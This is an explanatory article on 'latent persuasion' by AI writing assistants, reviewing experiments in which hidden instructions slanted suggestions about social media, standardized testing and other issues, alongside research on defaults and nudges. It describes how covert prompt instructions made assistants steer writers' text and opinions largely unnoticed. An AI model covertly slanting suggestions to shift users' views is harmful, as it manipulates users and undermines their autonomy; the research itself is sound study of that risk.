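# Latent Persuasion by AI Writing Assistants and the Ethics of Defaults

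## How writing assistants suggest text, and what latent persuasion means

AI writing assistants are programs that suggest text to people as they write. They can finish a sentence, turn notes into a draft, or revise existing text. Most now run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Such a model may produce some opinions more readily than others, and researchers have tested whether this changes what people write and later believe. This effect is sometimes called latent persuasion. The ethical debate about it draws on an older one over whether governments and companies may steer people by choosing the default, the option that applies when a person does nothing.

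In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment with 1,506 participants, for which they built a Reddit-style page with a post asking whether social media is good for society. Suppose a person replying to the post types a critical sentence and pauses. After about a second and a half, grey text begins to appear at the cursor, letter by letter, arguing that social media is good for society. The writer can accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different suggestion, or keep typing.

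### From a pause to a sentence

In that experiment, when the writer paused for 750 milliseconds, the editor sent the text so far to a server. The server placed an instruction before the text, telling the model to explain why social media is good for society (or bad, for other participants). Early trials showed that this was not enough, because when a writer argued firmly for one side, the model's continuation matched the writer's view. So the researchers inserted a second instruction just before the writer's last sentence, asking for one more sentence on the side they wanted. The server removed both instructions before anything reached the screen, so the writer never saw them.

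The language model takes the instructions and generates the text that appears on the screen. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model as a function from a string of words to a probability distribution over all possible next words. (Strictly, the units are tokens, chunks of text that average roughly three-quarters of an English word.) Suppose the text so far is "Social media has made people more" and, for simplicity, only three words can follow: "connected" with a probability of 50%, "isolated" with 30% and "informed" with 20%. The software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, computes a new distribution for the next word, and repeats until the suggestion reaches the required length.

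A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. The software raises each word's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At 0.85, the temperature Jakesch and colleagues used, probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent become about 53, 29 and 18 percent. When the temperature is close to zero, the software picks the most likely word almost every time.

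A hidden instruction to argue that social media is good might change the original probabilities to 70%, 5% and 25%. The assistant can still suggest "isolated", and a writer who sees "connected" at the cursor can't tell whether its probability was 50% or 70%. Across a thousand writers, though, "connected" would come up about two hundred more times. This slant is in the frequencies, which no single user can observe.

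The 2023 experiment used GPT-3, and today's systems are far more capable. They still usually generate text by repeating a cycle of reading the context, computing probabilities and drawing a word, but the context has grown. Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026) describes an assistant that uses the user's files and past email as well as their current request.

### Where a slant can enter

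A slant in suggestions is easiest to see when it comes from hidden instructions, because somebody wrote them. It can also come, less visibly, from the training text. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of co-writing with AI, cites several earlier papers to show that suggestions can inherit biases and dominant views from this text. If the text praises a policy more often than it criticises it, the model becomes more likely to suggest praise, even if nobody intended that. Switching to a rival product may not help much, since different companies train on much of the same internet.

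After the first stage of training, which only teaches the model to predict text, developers train it further to give responses they judge to be good. They may supply examples of ideal answers or have a second model grade its output, and they usually add safety limits. A preference for cheerful or carefully balanced answers can change what the model writes about social media or gun control, even though the preference isn't about either subject.

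The interface also matters. Older typing aids suggested one to three words, partly because reading a longer suggestion could take more time than typing it. A single word can hardly convey an argument, but the assistant in the 2023 experiment kept requesting text until it had at least two sentences, enough for a claim and a reason. Jakesch and colleagues treat the interface's design as part of the influence because it determines when and where a generated opinion appears. A suggestion that appears before the writer has decided what to say may well work differently from one the writer has to request.

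### Inline suggestions, drafts and rewrites

The grey text in the opening case is an inline suggestion, a continuation shown at the cursor that the writer can accept, change or ignore. An assistant can also expand a writer's notes into a much longer draft, and the amount the writer provides can vary. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people state their view of a political proposal as a number from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a full paragraph, and then gave a model only one of the three. A model can take the writer's reasons from the bullet points, but if it gets only a number, such as 70, it has to supply every reason itself.

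When an assistant rewrites a finished text, it can change the opinion the writer has already expressed. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, illustrate this with an invented social media post: "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The writer clicks "Improve my post" and gets back a call to "embrace the potential of AI" and to revolutionize education for every student. The new version keeps the topic and the writer's side but drops the "might." LinkedIn offered a feature for improving posts for more than two years before discontinuing it.

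People mix these forms. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), participants could use an assistant however they liked on an essay about money and happiness. Some asked it for ideas or for comments on their writing, some had it expand their points or finish an essay they had begun, and others had it write the whole essay.

Rewriting appears to be the most common of the three, at least among the uses that anyone has counted. Chatterji and colleagues report that in mid-2025, writing made up 24% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans and about 40% of the work-related ones. Roughly two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied, which includes translation and summary as well as editing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than a billion users and that writing is still among the leading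 uses.

Office software is used in similar ways. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts sent to Microsoft's workplace chatbot in one week of February 2026. Almost a quarter were requests to edit text. Requests to generate new content, a broader category than drafting from notes, ranged from about 7% of prompts in software and IT jobs to 16% in the creative arts.

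YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025) surveyed 1,147 American adults in August 2025. Of these, 60% said they never used AI tools to help them write, and 12% said they did so at least weekly. Those who used the tools could name several purposes: 48% had reworded particular sentences, 35% had had AI write parts of a text, and 33% had revised whole documents or messages. 18% had let AI write an entire text that they then edited, and 8% had sent one without editing it.

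Inline suggestions are missing from all these counts. YouGov did not ask about them, and Counts and colleagues left out whatever happens inside a document rather than in the chat window. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Google adds new AI features to Gmail* reported that Gmail has more than 3 billion users and that its drafting tool, Help Me Write, was the most widely available of the AI features Google announced in January 2026. Fortune (2026) cites internal company data that 70% of business customers' staff who used Help Me Write took its suggestion. That figure covers people who had asked for help, so it doesn't measure how often people accept phrases they did not request. Someone who accepts such a phrase may not think of it as using AI.

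### Latent persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues introduced the term "latent persuasion" for cases where a language model produces some views more often than others and so shifts its users' opinions. They contrasted it with ordinary persuasion, in which someone decides what an audience should believe, then writes and delivers a message to that end. Someone who receives a campaign leaflet, for example, can ask who sent it and why.

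With a writing assistant, those questions may have no answer. There is no single message, because each writer gets different suggestions based on their own words. The suggestions may favor a view by accident, without the developers noticing, and this bias may vary with the user, the product and the context. The person being influenced is also an author, and readers take the sentences they accept, published under their name, as their opinion.

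"Latent" describes how the influence is conveyed, and it can still be deliberate. The researchers slanted their own assistant on purpose, partly to find out whether others could do the same. A company that wanted to favour one side of an issue could use the same method, a line of hidden text.

The theory of latent persuasion extends the idea of a default from choices to opinions. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, or the one that is easiest to take. For example, an employer sets a default when it enrols staff in a pension plan unless they object. Staff can still opt out, but staying in takes less effort. On this account, a writing assistant similarly makes some views easy to express and leaves the writer to find words for the rest.

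Some assistants' suggestions resemble defaults more closely than others. When a rewrite or finished draft is already in the message box, a writer who changes nothing sends that text, much as with the pension plan. An inline suggestion disappears if the writer keeps typing, so it is a default only in the looser sense of being the easiest option to take. Writers also see only the sentence the software generated, not the others it might have generated, whereas an employee can read both options on a form.

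Research on defaults would lead one to expect roughly that people will leave a convenient sentence in place. It is a larger claim that they later come to hold the view in that sentence. Research on pension forms cannot establish this, because someone may stay in the default plan for thirty years without forming any opinion about pensions.

### Three outcomes and how to measure them

An assistant can therefore change three things, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others.

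One way to look for latent persuasion is to measure expressed opinion, the view that the words of a text convey. Jakesch and colleagues split each post into sentences and paid independent judges to mark whether each sentence called social media good for society, bad, both or neither. Tsirtsis and colleagues used software to score each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

Readers also form an impression of the writer that goes well beyond the writer's position on the issue. Röttger and colleagues had readers judge each paragraph on 29 points, including how confident, angry or educated its author seemed. An edit can change those judgements without changing the argument.

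Researchers usually measure the writer's own attitude with a survey question. In the 2023 experiment, the question was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers did not ask it straight after the writing task, so that participants would be less likely to give the answer they thought was wanted. A writer's text and attitude can differ. A hurried writer may accept a sentence they do not believe, and someone who rejects every suggestion may still be influenced by an argument they read in one.

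Researchers use random assignment to test whether the assistant changed people's opinions. People who choose to use an assistant probably differ from those who don't, in age or in confidence as writers, and those differences could explain a gap in their opinions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in every respect, including their initial opinions. Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's overall view before the task, because stating it might have committed people to it. Random assignment allowed them to compare the groups' answers afterwards instead.

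Suppose 200 people write about social media, half of them with a slanted assistant, and then rate social media's value to society from 1 to 5. The unassisted group averages 3.0 and the assisted group 3.2. The effect size, d, is the gap between these averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If the standard deviation is 1.0, d is 0.2 divided by 1.0, or 0.2. A gap of 5 points on a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 25 also gives d = 0.2, so researchers use d to compare experiments with different questions.

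By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the example, a gap of 0.2 could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 20 people in 100 moved up a full point and the rest didn't move. The gap could also be due to chance. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, so the data are compatible with no effect. With 500 in each group, it narrows to between 0.08 and 0.32.

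## Experiments on defaults and nudges

### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. One group imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up. Another group imagined a state where people were donors unless they objected. Both groups could change their status with a mouse click. In the opt-in group, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% in the opt-out group.

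Another group had no default and had to choose. Of these people, 79% chose to donate, almost as many as the 82% in the opt-out group. So making donation the default seems to have added little, while making people sign up cut the share of donors nearly in half. If the groups were of equal size, each had about 54 members, and the three-point gap is uncertain by some 15 points either way. Without the no-default group, nobody could have told which of the two defaults had influenced people's choices. Experiments on writing assistants need a similar comparison. If one group writes with an assistant slanted for a policy, another writes with an assistant slanted against it, and their opinions then differ, researchers need a group that wrote unaided to tell which assistant influenced opinions.

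Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates for organ donation across European countries. Where people had to sign up, between 4% (Denmark) and 28% (the Netherlands) had consented. Where the law presumed consent, the rate ranged from 86% in Sweden to more than 99% in Austria, France and several other countries. A Dutch campaign to persuade people to sign up sent out more than 12 million letters in a country of 15.8 million people, but the consent rate did not change.

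These figures count an Austrian who has never thought about organ donation as consenting. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that even eminent writers have misread them, and quotes the behavioural scientist Dan Ariely as an example. Ariely described the chart as showing how many people are willing to donate, but it shows how many had not opted out.

Actual donations differed much less. After allowing for religion, education and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people where the law presumed consent and 14.1 where it did not, a difference of about 16%. Families can refuse even when the dead person had agreed, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a later review, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and stresses investment in the health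 services that procure organs.

Researchers have studied defaults on a larger scale, and with real money, in workplace pensions. Many American employers offer a retirement account called a 401(k), which takes a share of each month's salary. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea (2001) compared staff who joined a company before and after it began enrolling new employees automatically. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, report that those who joined after the change were 50% more likely to take part. American law now requires most new 401(k) plans to enrol staff automatically.

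The gap in participation narrows over time because many people who have to sign up eventually do. In NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, about 25% of workers who joined before automatic enrolment were saving after one month, 55% after two and 80% by month 20.

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined how much money people had kept by the time they left the firm. The researchers studied nine firms that had introduced automatic enrolment, automatic yearly increases in contributions, or both, and compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Projecting forward from the first year's contributions, as the early studies did, gave an average gain in saving of 2.6% of income. When the researchers followed people for longer and subtracted what they lost or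 withdrew, the gain was 0.6%.

Several things reduced the effect of automatic saving. Employees who had to sign up raised their contributions faster than those enrolled automatically. Many people left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions, and departing employees withdrew 42% of their balances as cash. Many also declined the automatic yearly increases in contributions. In a wider set of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first increase, and 29% accepted the third. Nine firms is a small sample, but Choi and colleagues cite similar withdrawal rates from records covering more than two million people.

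### Why people keep the default

Researchers usually propose three reasons why people keep defaults. People may read a default as a recommendation from whoever set it. Keeping it also saves them the effort of acting and of working out what they want. Finally, they may feel that they already own the default, so switching feels like giving something up. *Default pull* (2012) adds inattention, since some people never notice that they had a choice.

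The best way to weaken a default depends on why people keep it. Simplifying the form helps if people keep the default because switching is a nuisance, but it does not help if they think the default is official advice.

McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein tested the recommendation account in 2006. A later preregistered replication, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, repeated three of their studies with 602 Americans and reproduced all three results. People who were more willing to be organ donors were also more likely to think that others should donate and that donation should be the default. Other participants were told which default a policymaker had chosen, for organ donation or a pension plan, and inferred what the policymaker preferred and wanted others to do.

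The replication also added a condition with no default. Participants still guessed at the policymaker's attitude there, and they saw an opt-in rule as closer to having no default than an opt-out rule. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, however, the opt-in group was the one that differed from the no-default group. If people regard an opt-in rule as close to neutral, an implied recommendation can hardly explain why that rule halved the number of donors. The two experiments measured different things in different samples, so the conflict is only suggestive, but it is a reason to look for other causes.

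Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to separate the three causes in a single setting. Participants imagined that a contractor had finished work on their house and fitted 18 light bulbs. For some participants these were incandescent bulbs, at $9 for the set, and for others they were efficient fluorescent bulbs, at $54. The contractor offered to swap them without charging for labour. In the first experiment, with 190 people, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already in place, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were.

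Before choosing, participants wrote down every thought they had about the decision and marked which bulb each thought favoured. The researchers were testing a theory that people decide by asking themselves one question at a time, such as "why keep this?" and then "why change?", and that answering the first makes it harder to remember answers to the second. A default would then work by determining which question comes first.

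They scored the order of the thoughts as

Order = 2 × (median position of thoughts favouring the other bulb − median position of thoughts favouring the default) ÷ number of thoughts.

If someone lists four thoughts, the first two for the default and the last two for the alternative, the median positions are 1.5 and 3.5. The score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1, the maximum. The opposite order gives −1. As the theory predicts, people tended to list more merits for whichever bulb was already in place, and to list them earlier. Those whose early thoughts favoured the fluorescent bulbs chose incandescent ones 9% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest.

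There was little evidence for the other two causes. Participants rated how much they had chosen a bulb because the contractor seemed to want it, because most people would, or because it was easier, and none of these ratings predicted who kept the default. The ratings are weak evidence because people may not know why they made a choice, so a second experiment also timed 126 participants. The faster half kept the default 57% of the time and the slower half 62%, so there was no sign that people kept it to finish sooner. However, switching took almost no effort in this scenario, so effort had little chance to affect the choice.

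A link between thoughts and choices could also arise because people who already prefer a bulb probably think of its merits first. So in a third experiment, again with 126 people, Dinner and colleagues told participants which bulb's merits to list first. The choices of the two default groups differed by 39 percentage points when participants started with the default bulb, but by 7 points, well within what chance could produce, when they started with the other bulb. The researchers concluded that reversing the order had eliminated the default effect.

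The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which setting a bulb as the default and listing its merits first each pull people toward it separately. The two effects would add up when they favour the same bulb and roughly cancel when they don't. On either explanation, the order in which people consider reasons can matter about as much as the default itself. Whether defaults work mainly through that order is less certain, particularly with about 30 people in each of the four groups.

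Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for the same causes across many published experiments. Two trained coders rated how strongly each study's design suggested that the default was recommended, made it easier to keep, or presented it as the existing state of affairs. Default effects were larger in studies that more strongly suggested a recommendation or presented the default as the existing state of affairs, though the evidence for the latter became marginal under a stricter statistical method. Ease made no measurable difference, but few of the experiments varied it much. Governments sometimes do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarised statement.

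### How large the effects are

That last comparison comes from a meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, which pooled 58 data sets from earlier studies, with 73,675 participants in total. It found an average effect of d = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In yes-or-no choices, making "yes" the default raised the share of people choosing it by an average of 27 percentage points. The effects varied widely, with a clear positive effect in 46 data sets, no clear effect in ten and a negative effect in two. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices.

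Defaults are one kind of nudge, an intervention that changes how options are presented without removing any or greatly changing their cost. Other nudges include reminders, smaller plates and letters comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. Within months, two groups of researchers published letters arguing that selective publication accounted for much of this effect.

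Selective publication can make an ineffective nudge appear to work. Suppose a nudge has no effect, and a thousand teams each test it on 100 people, half of whom get the nudge. By chance, their estimates of the effect size d will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. About 25 teams will get a result above 0.39, roughly the point at which a positive effect in a study of this size counts as statistically significant. If journals publish only those 25 results, the average published effect is about 0.47. If they also publish 25 of the other results, the average is still about 0.23.

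Selective publication inflates the results of large studies much less. With 5,000 people in each group, an estimate needs to reach only 0.04 to be significant, so a lucky result raises the average very little. When publication is selective, small studies therefore tend to report bigger effects than large ones, and statisticians use that pattern to estimate what is missing.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data that Mertens and colleagues had collected. Their method fits many statistical models with different assumptions about whether there is a real effect and which studies get published. It then averages the models, giving more weight to those that predict the data well. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives the corrected average as 0.04 for this letter and −0.01 for the other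 letter, *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, by Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022).

Some nudges could work even if the average effect is near zero. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, objected to averaging studies that have so little in common, and its criticism applies to the average of 0.04 as much as to the average of 0.43. An average that combines studies of pension enrolment and plate sizes doesn't predict the result of either. In their reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accepted that the variation between studies was an important issue. Their original letter had already allowed for it. PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging* quotes them as writing that "some nudges might be effective" even where the evidence is against an average effect.

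Another way to avoid publication bias is to use trials that nobody selected for publication. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) compared nudges in academic journals with those run by government "nudge units", teams that test such methods on real services. According to Choi and colleagues, the government trials had smaller effects, and publication bias accounted for 60–70% of the difference. Other differences between the two sets of trials would have to explain the rest, so the academic results would probably overstate what a government department can expect even if they were perfectly corrected for publication bias.

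DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their comparison, so their discount cannot simply be applied to the 0.68. Szaszi and colleagues also make an exception for defaults when they warn against expecting large and consistent effects. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for publication bias using trim-and-fill, a method that plots each result against its precision and, if one side of the plot looks sparse, adds hypothetical studies to make it symmetrical. It added eight studies, all of which raised the average, bringing it to 0.80. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that people may not bother to write up another demonstration of an effect that everyone thinks is strong.

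This test is less reassuring than it looks because trim-and-fill assumes that results would scatter evenly around one average if no studies were missing. Default effects differ so much between settings that a lopsided plot could have causes other than missing studies. The pension studies provide better support. Choi and colleagues used company records on more than 118,000 employees and still found a small effect on long-run savings. However, their sample may overrepresent successful policies, because they found some of them by searching the records for sudden jumps in the number of employees at one contribution rate. Defaults probably survive correction better than most nudges, but it is harder to say how much of the 0.68 would remain under a method like Maier's.

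Newer work has mostly added to the doubts about nudges in general. *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) connects these doubts to the wider replication crisis, in which many well-known results in the social sciences shrank or disappeared when researchers repeated the experiments. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) corrected for publication bias and reached the conclusion in their title, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*. František Bartoš worked on both that paper and the 2022 reanalysis, so the two are not wholly independent.

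### From a default choice to a suggested sentence

Inattention helps keep people in a default, but it makes them less likely to accept an inline suggestion, which disappears if they keep typing. It can still lead people to accept a rewrite that is already in the message box, since a busy person may send the text after only skimming it. Estimates from default experiments therefore apply better to rewrites and finished drafts than to inline suggestions.

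Effort matters more in writing than it did in the laboratory. Johnson and Goldstein's participants could switch with one click, and the contractor would have changed the bulbs for free. A writer who rejects a suggested sentence has to compose another, and has to do so again at the next pause. Earlier studies found no effect of ease, but that is weak evidence about writing with suggestions. A writer may also face dozens of suggestions in an hour, each saving a little effort, whereas pension savers decide once and may not revisit the choice for years.

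It is less clear whether people would read a suggestion as a recommendation. When employers and governments set defaults, people draw conclusions about why they chose them. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite evidence that a default has less effect when people distrust whoever set it. A writer who thinks of the assistant as a typing aid has nobody to distrust, and may take the suggestion as the sort of thing people usually write. That could make the suggestion less influential than official advice, or harder to resist.

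The light-bulb experiments are the closest parallel to writing assistants. Their participants had to think of their own reasons, and the default affected which ones came to mind first. A writing assistant can put a reason on the screen before the writer has thought of any. If early reasons make later ones harder to think of, a slanted suggestion should have more influence at the start of a text than after the writer has made several points. Experimenters could test this by varying when the suggestions begin.

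Default experiments nearly always record choices rather than beliefs. The thought lists in the light-bulb study come closer to measuring attitudes, but only within minutes of the choice and on a subject few people feel strongly about. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 paper on self-regulation, reports that a nudge's success depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours. If AI writing suggestions work the same way, writers would mostly accept sentences they already half agreed with, and their texts could change a good deal without their attitudes changing.

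Choi and colleagues describe a similar finding by Taha Choukhmane about workers who move to an employer where they must sign up for the pension plan. Those whose previous employer enrolled them automatically are less likely to save in the new plan than those who had to sign up at their previous job too. Automatic enrolment had put money in workers' accounts without making them keener to save.

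## Experiments with deliberately slanted writing assistants

The 2023 experiment on social media recorded what people wrote and, a few minutes later, what they said they believed. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned 1,506 US residents to three groups. Of these, 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society, and 491 had one with instructions to argue that it is bad. Everyone had to write at least five sentences, and the whole task took about six minutes on average.

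People who wrote unaided were slightly critical of social media. Judges marked 38% of their sentences as negative about its effect on society, 28% as positive and about 28% as both. The odds of a positive sentence were 2.04 times as high with the favourable assistant as in unaided writing, and the odds of a negative sentence were 2.0 times as high with the critical assistant.

Doubling the odds less than doubles the share, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A share of 28% corresponds to odds of 0.28 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.39. Multiplying those odds by 2.04 gives 0.79, or a share of 44%. By the same calculation, the share of critical sentences rises from 38% to about 55%.

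The 95% confidence interval for the figure of 2.04 runs from 1.83 to 2.30, about as narrow as it would be if 9,223 different people had written one sentence each. But each participant wrote about six, and someone who praises social media in one sentence will tend to praise it in the next, so the real uncertainty is larger, though not nearly large enough to make the effect disappear. Jakesch and colleagues also gave each post an average score between −1 (every sentence critical) and 1 (every sentence favourable). Posts in the assisted groups moved about 0.29 points toward the assistant's slant, an effect size of 0.5.

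Participants earned $1.50, so some may have accepted suggestions just to finish the task, but only one in ten let the assistant write more than three-quarters of the post. One in four accepted nothing. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, about 25% mixed their own words with the assistant's, and 11.5% came entirely from the assistant. *Reactive Writers*, which reanalysed 1,291 of these sessions, measured the amount of text instead and found that people with an assistant took 31% of their essay from it on average. They saved little time, finishing in about 250 seconds compared with 269 for people writing alone.

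Haste seems to have played a part. Among people who wrote their post in under 160 seconds, the shift was 0.38 points, compared with 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the randomly assigned groups, because accepting suggestions also makes people finish sooner, so a short writing time may not mean that the writer didn't care. Still, convenience alone can hardly explain a clear shift among people who spent four minutes or more on five sentences.

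The assistants also affected which subjects people wrote about. In *Reactive Writers*, a language model sorted the text into 20 topics. People with the favourable assistant gave more space to global connections than the unassisted group did, and people with the critical one gave more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. But someone can write about bullying because it appeared in a suggestion and still think social media does more good than harm.

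### From the post to the survey

In the survey after the writing task, 35% of the unassisted group said social media is good for society and 33% said it is not. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good. Jakesch and colleagues calculated effect sizes of 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. With about 500 people in each group, each estimate is uncertain by about 0.12 either way, so the true effects could be as small as 0.07 or as large as 0.34.

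The posts shifted by half a standard deviation and the survey answers by about a fifth of one, so the assistants changed what people wrote much more than what they said they believed. A researcher who relied only on the posts to measure opinion would have overestimated the change in attitudes.

The unassisted group is an awkward comparison because its members lacked an assistant altogether, and not just a slanted one. Perhaps any clever typing aid makes people feel better about technology. The two assisted groups allow a check. Suppose that having an assistant shifts opinion by *a* whatever its slant, and that the slant shifts it by *s* toward the assistant's side. Then

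a + s = 0.22 and a − s = −0.19,

which gives s = 0.205 and a = 0.015. On these figures, nearly all of the shift came from the slant. The split between *a* and *s* assumes that both slants were equally strong. The direct comparison of the two assisted groups doesn't need that assumption. Both groups used the same software, and their answers differed by about 0.4 standard deviations.

Participants might also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. When asked about the purpose of the study, about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions. For those people alone to have produced the whole shift, they would have had to move by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations (0.205 ÷ 0.14), which is hard to believe. Some of the others may have suspected the purpose without reporting it. People who have just written five sentences against social media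 may also want to be consistent when a survey asks about it minutes later. Separating the question from the end of the writing task probably reduced this pressure without removing it.

### What the writers noticed

Few participants objected to the slant. Jakesch and colleagues asked whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", and 10% of people who shared the assistant's view disagreed, compared with 30% of people who held the opposite view. More than half of the people with the opposite view still agreed. Most participants also thought the assistant was knowledgeable, and even among those it contradicted, only 15% said it wasn't.

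The slant was strong. Judges rated a sample of the full sentences that the assistant proposed, and marked 86% as supporting the intended side and 8% as balanced. If someone saw five such sentences, there was a 47% chance (0.86 to the fifth power) that all five would support the intended side. When the assistant completed a sentence the writer had begun, the share supporting the intended side fell to 62%, which would have made the slant harder to spot.

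The survey question may understate how observant participants were, because it combines two judgments. Someone who found the suggestions reasonable but one-sided would have had no good way to answer. A separate question, about whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" the participant's thinking and argument, has a similar flaw. About 34% of people who shared the assistant's view agreed that it had, compared with 20% of those who did not.

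The comparison between people who shared the assistant's view and people who opposed it has another weakness. The researchers asked people about their earlier opinions only at the end of the study, and the assistants affected these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. Suppose an undecided person accepts several favourable suggestions, comes to like social media a little more and then remembers having liked it all along. The analysis would count that person as having agreed with the assistant from the start. Such cases would create a link between agreeing with the assistant and accepting its suggestions, even if earlier opinions had no influence on what people accepted. This problem does not affect the main comparison between the three groups, which relies on random assignment rather than memory.

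### Five more topics

The obvious next steps were to try other subjects and to measure people's opinions beforehand. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) reported two experiments with 2,582 people in total. They had registered their plans for both in advance. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. Four of the six researchers had also worked on the 2023 paper, so the work extends the group's own result and is not an independent check on it.

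In the first experiment, described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. Some wrote unaided, some had a GPT-3.5-based assistant that favoured testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words, and others had no assistant but first read a list of the model's arguments for testing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated subjects, to make the purpose harder to guess.

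People who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote unaided. The news reports don't give an effect size. Answers on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation between 1 and 1.5, so half a point would be about 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations. That would be larger than the effect in the 2023 experiment. The topic could explain the difference, since many people may have thought less about standardized tests than about social media.

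Reading the list also had less effect than using the assistant. A slanted assistant supplies arguments and also puts them into the writer's text. If the arguments alone were responsible, a list of them should work about as well. But the list differed from the suggestions in other ways too, since people read it once, before writing, while the assistant kept producing new text to fit what they had just typed. The preprint of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* interprets the list's smaller effect as evidence that people were influenced partly by putting the slanted views into their own writing. The published abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, concludes only that having the arguments fresh in mind does not fully explain the assistant's effect.

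This experiment had no group with an assistant slanted against testing, so it lacks the 2023 study's cleanest comparison, between assistants with opposite slants. The second experiment instead varied the direction of the slant by subject. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, genetically modified food, fracking or voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on the first two subjects and conservative on the other two. If merely having an assistant made people more liberal, for example, their views on fracking should have moved away from the assistant's position. Neuroscience News reports that opinions moved toward the assistant's position across topics and among people of different political leanings.

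Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant answering whether the death penalty should be illegal. After the participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested text saying that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The suggestion supplied a complete argument, with a legal authority, before the participant had stated a position.

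The researchers had asked participants for their opinions weeks earlier, so nobody had to recall an old opinion afterwards, and the gap was long enough for people to feel less bound by their first answer. According to Dolan, people who wrote with the assistant moved from their earlier positions toward the assistant's, while those who wrote without it did not move. So news between the two surveys can't explain the shift, and neither can simply writing about the subject.

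Adjusting for participants' earlier answers also makes an experiment more precise. If those answers have a correlation of *r* with the later ones, the adjustment removes a share r² of the variation between people. With r = 0.7, that is about half, which helps as much as doubling the number of participants. The added precision was important for the second experiment because its groups were small. Divided evenly, its participants come to about 274 per topic, spread over an unassisted group and several assisted ones, some of which were warned about the slant (with no visible benefit). The results are therefore better evidence of an average effect across the four topics than of an effect on any one.

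As in 2023, most people saw nothing wrong with the assistant. About three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News.

### People who accepted nothing

In news coverage of the research, Dolan writes that roughly 30% of those with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and that their opinions shifted as well. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also reports a shift among people who used none of the suggested text. If this is right, ignoring a slanted assistant's suggestions gives little protection.

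The lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, described it to Dolan a little differently, saying that "attitudes shifted even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". This could mean that the researchers analysed those participants separately and found a shift. It could also mean only that the average for the whole group shifted with those participants included, which would be a weaker finding.

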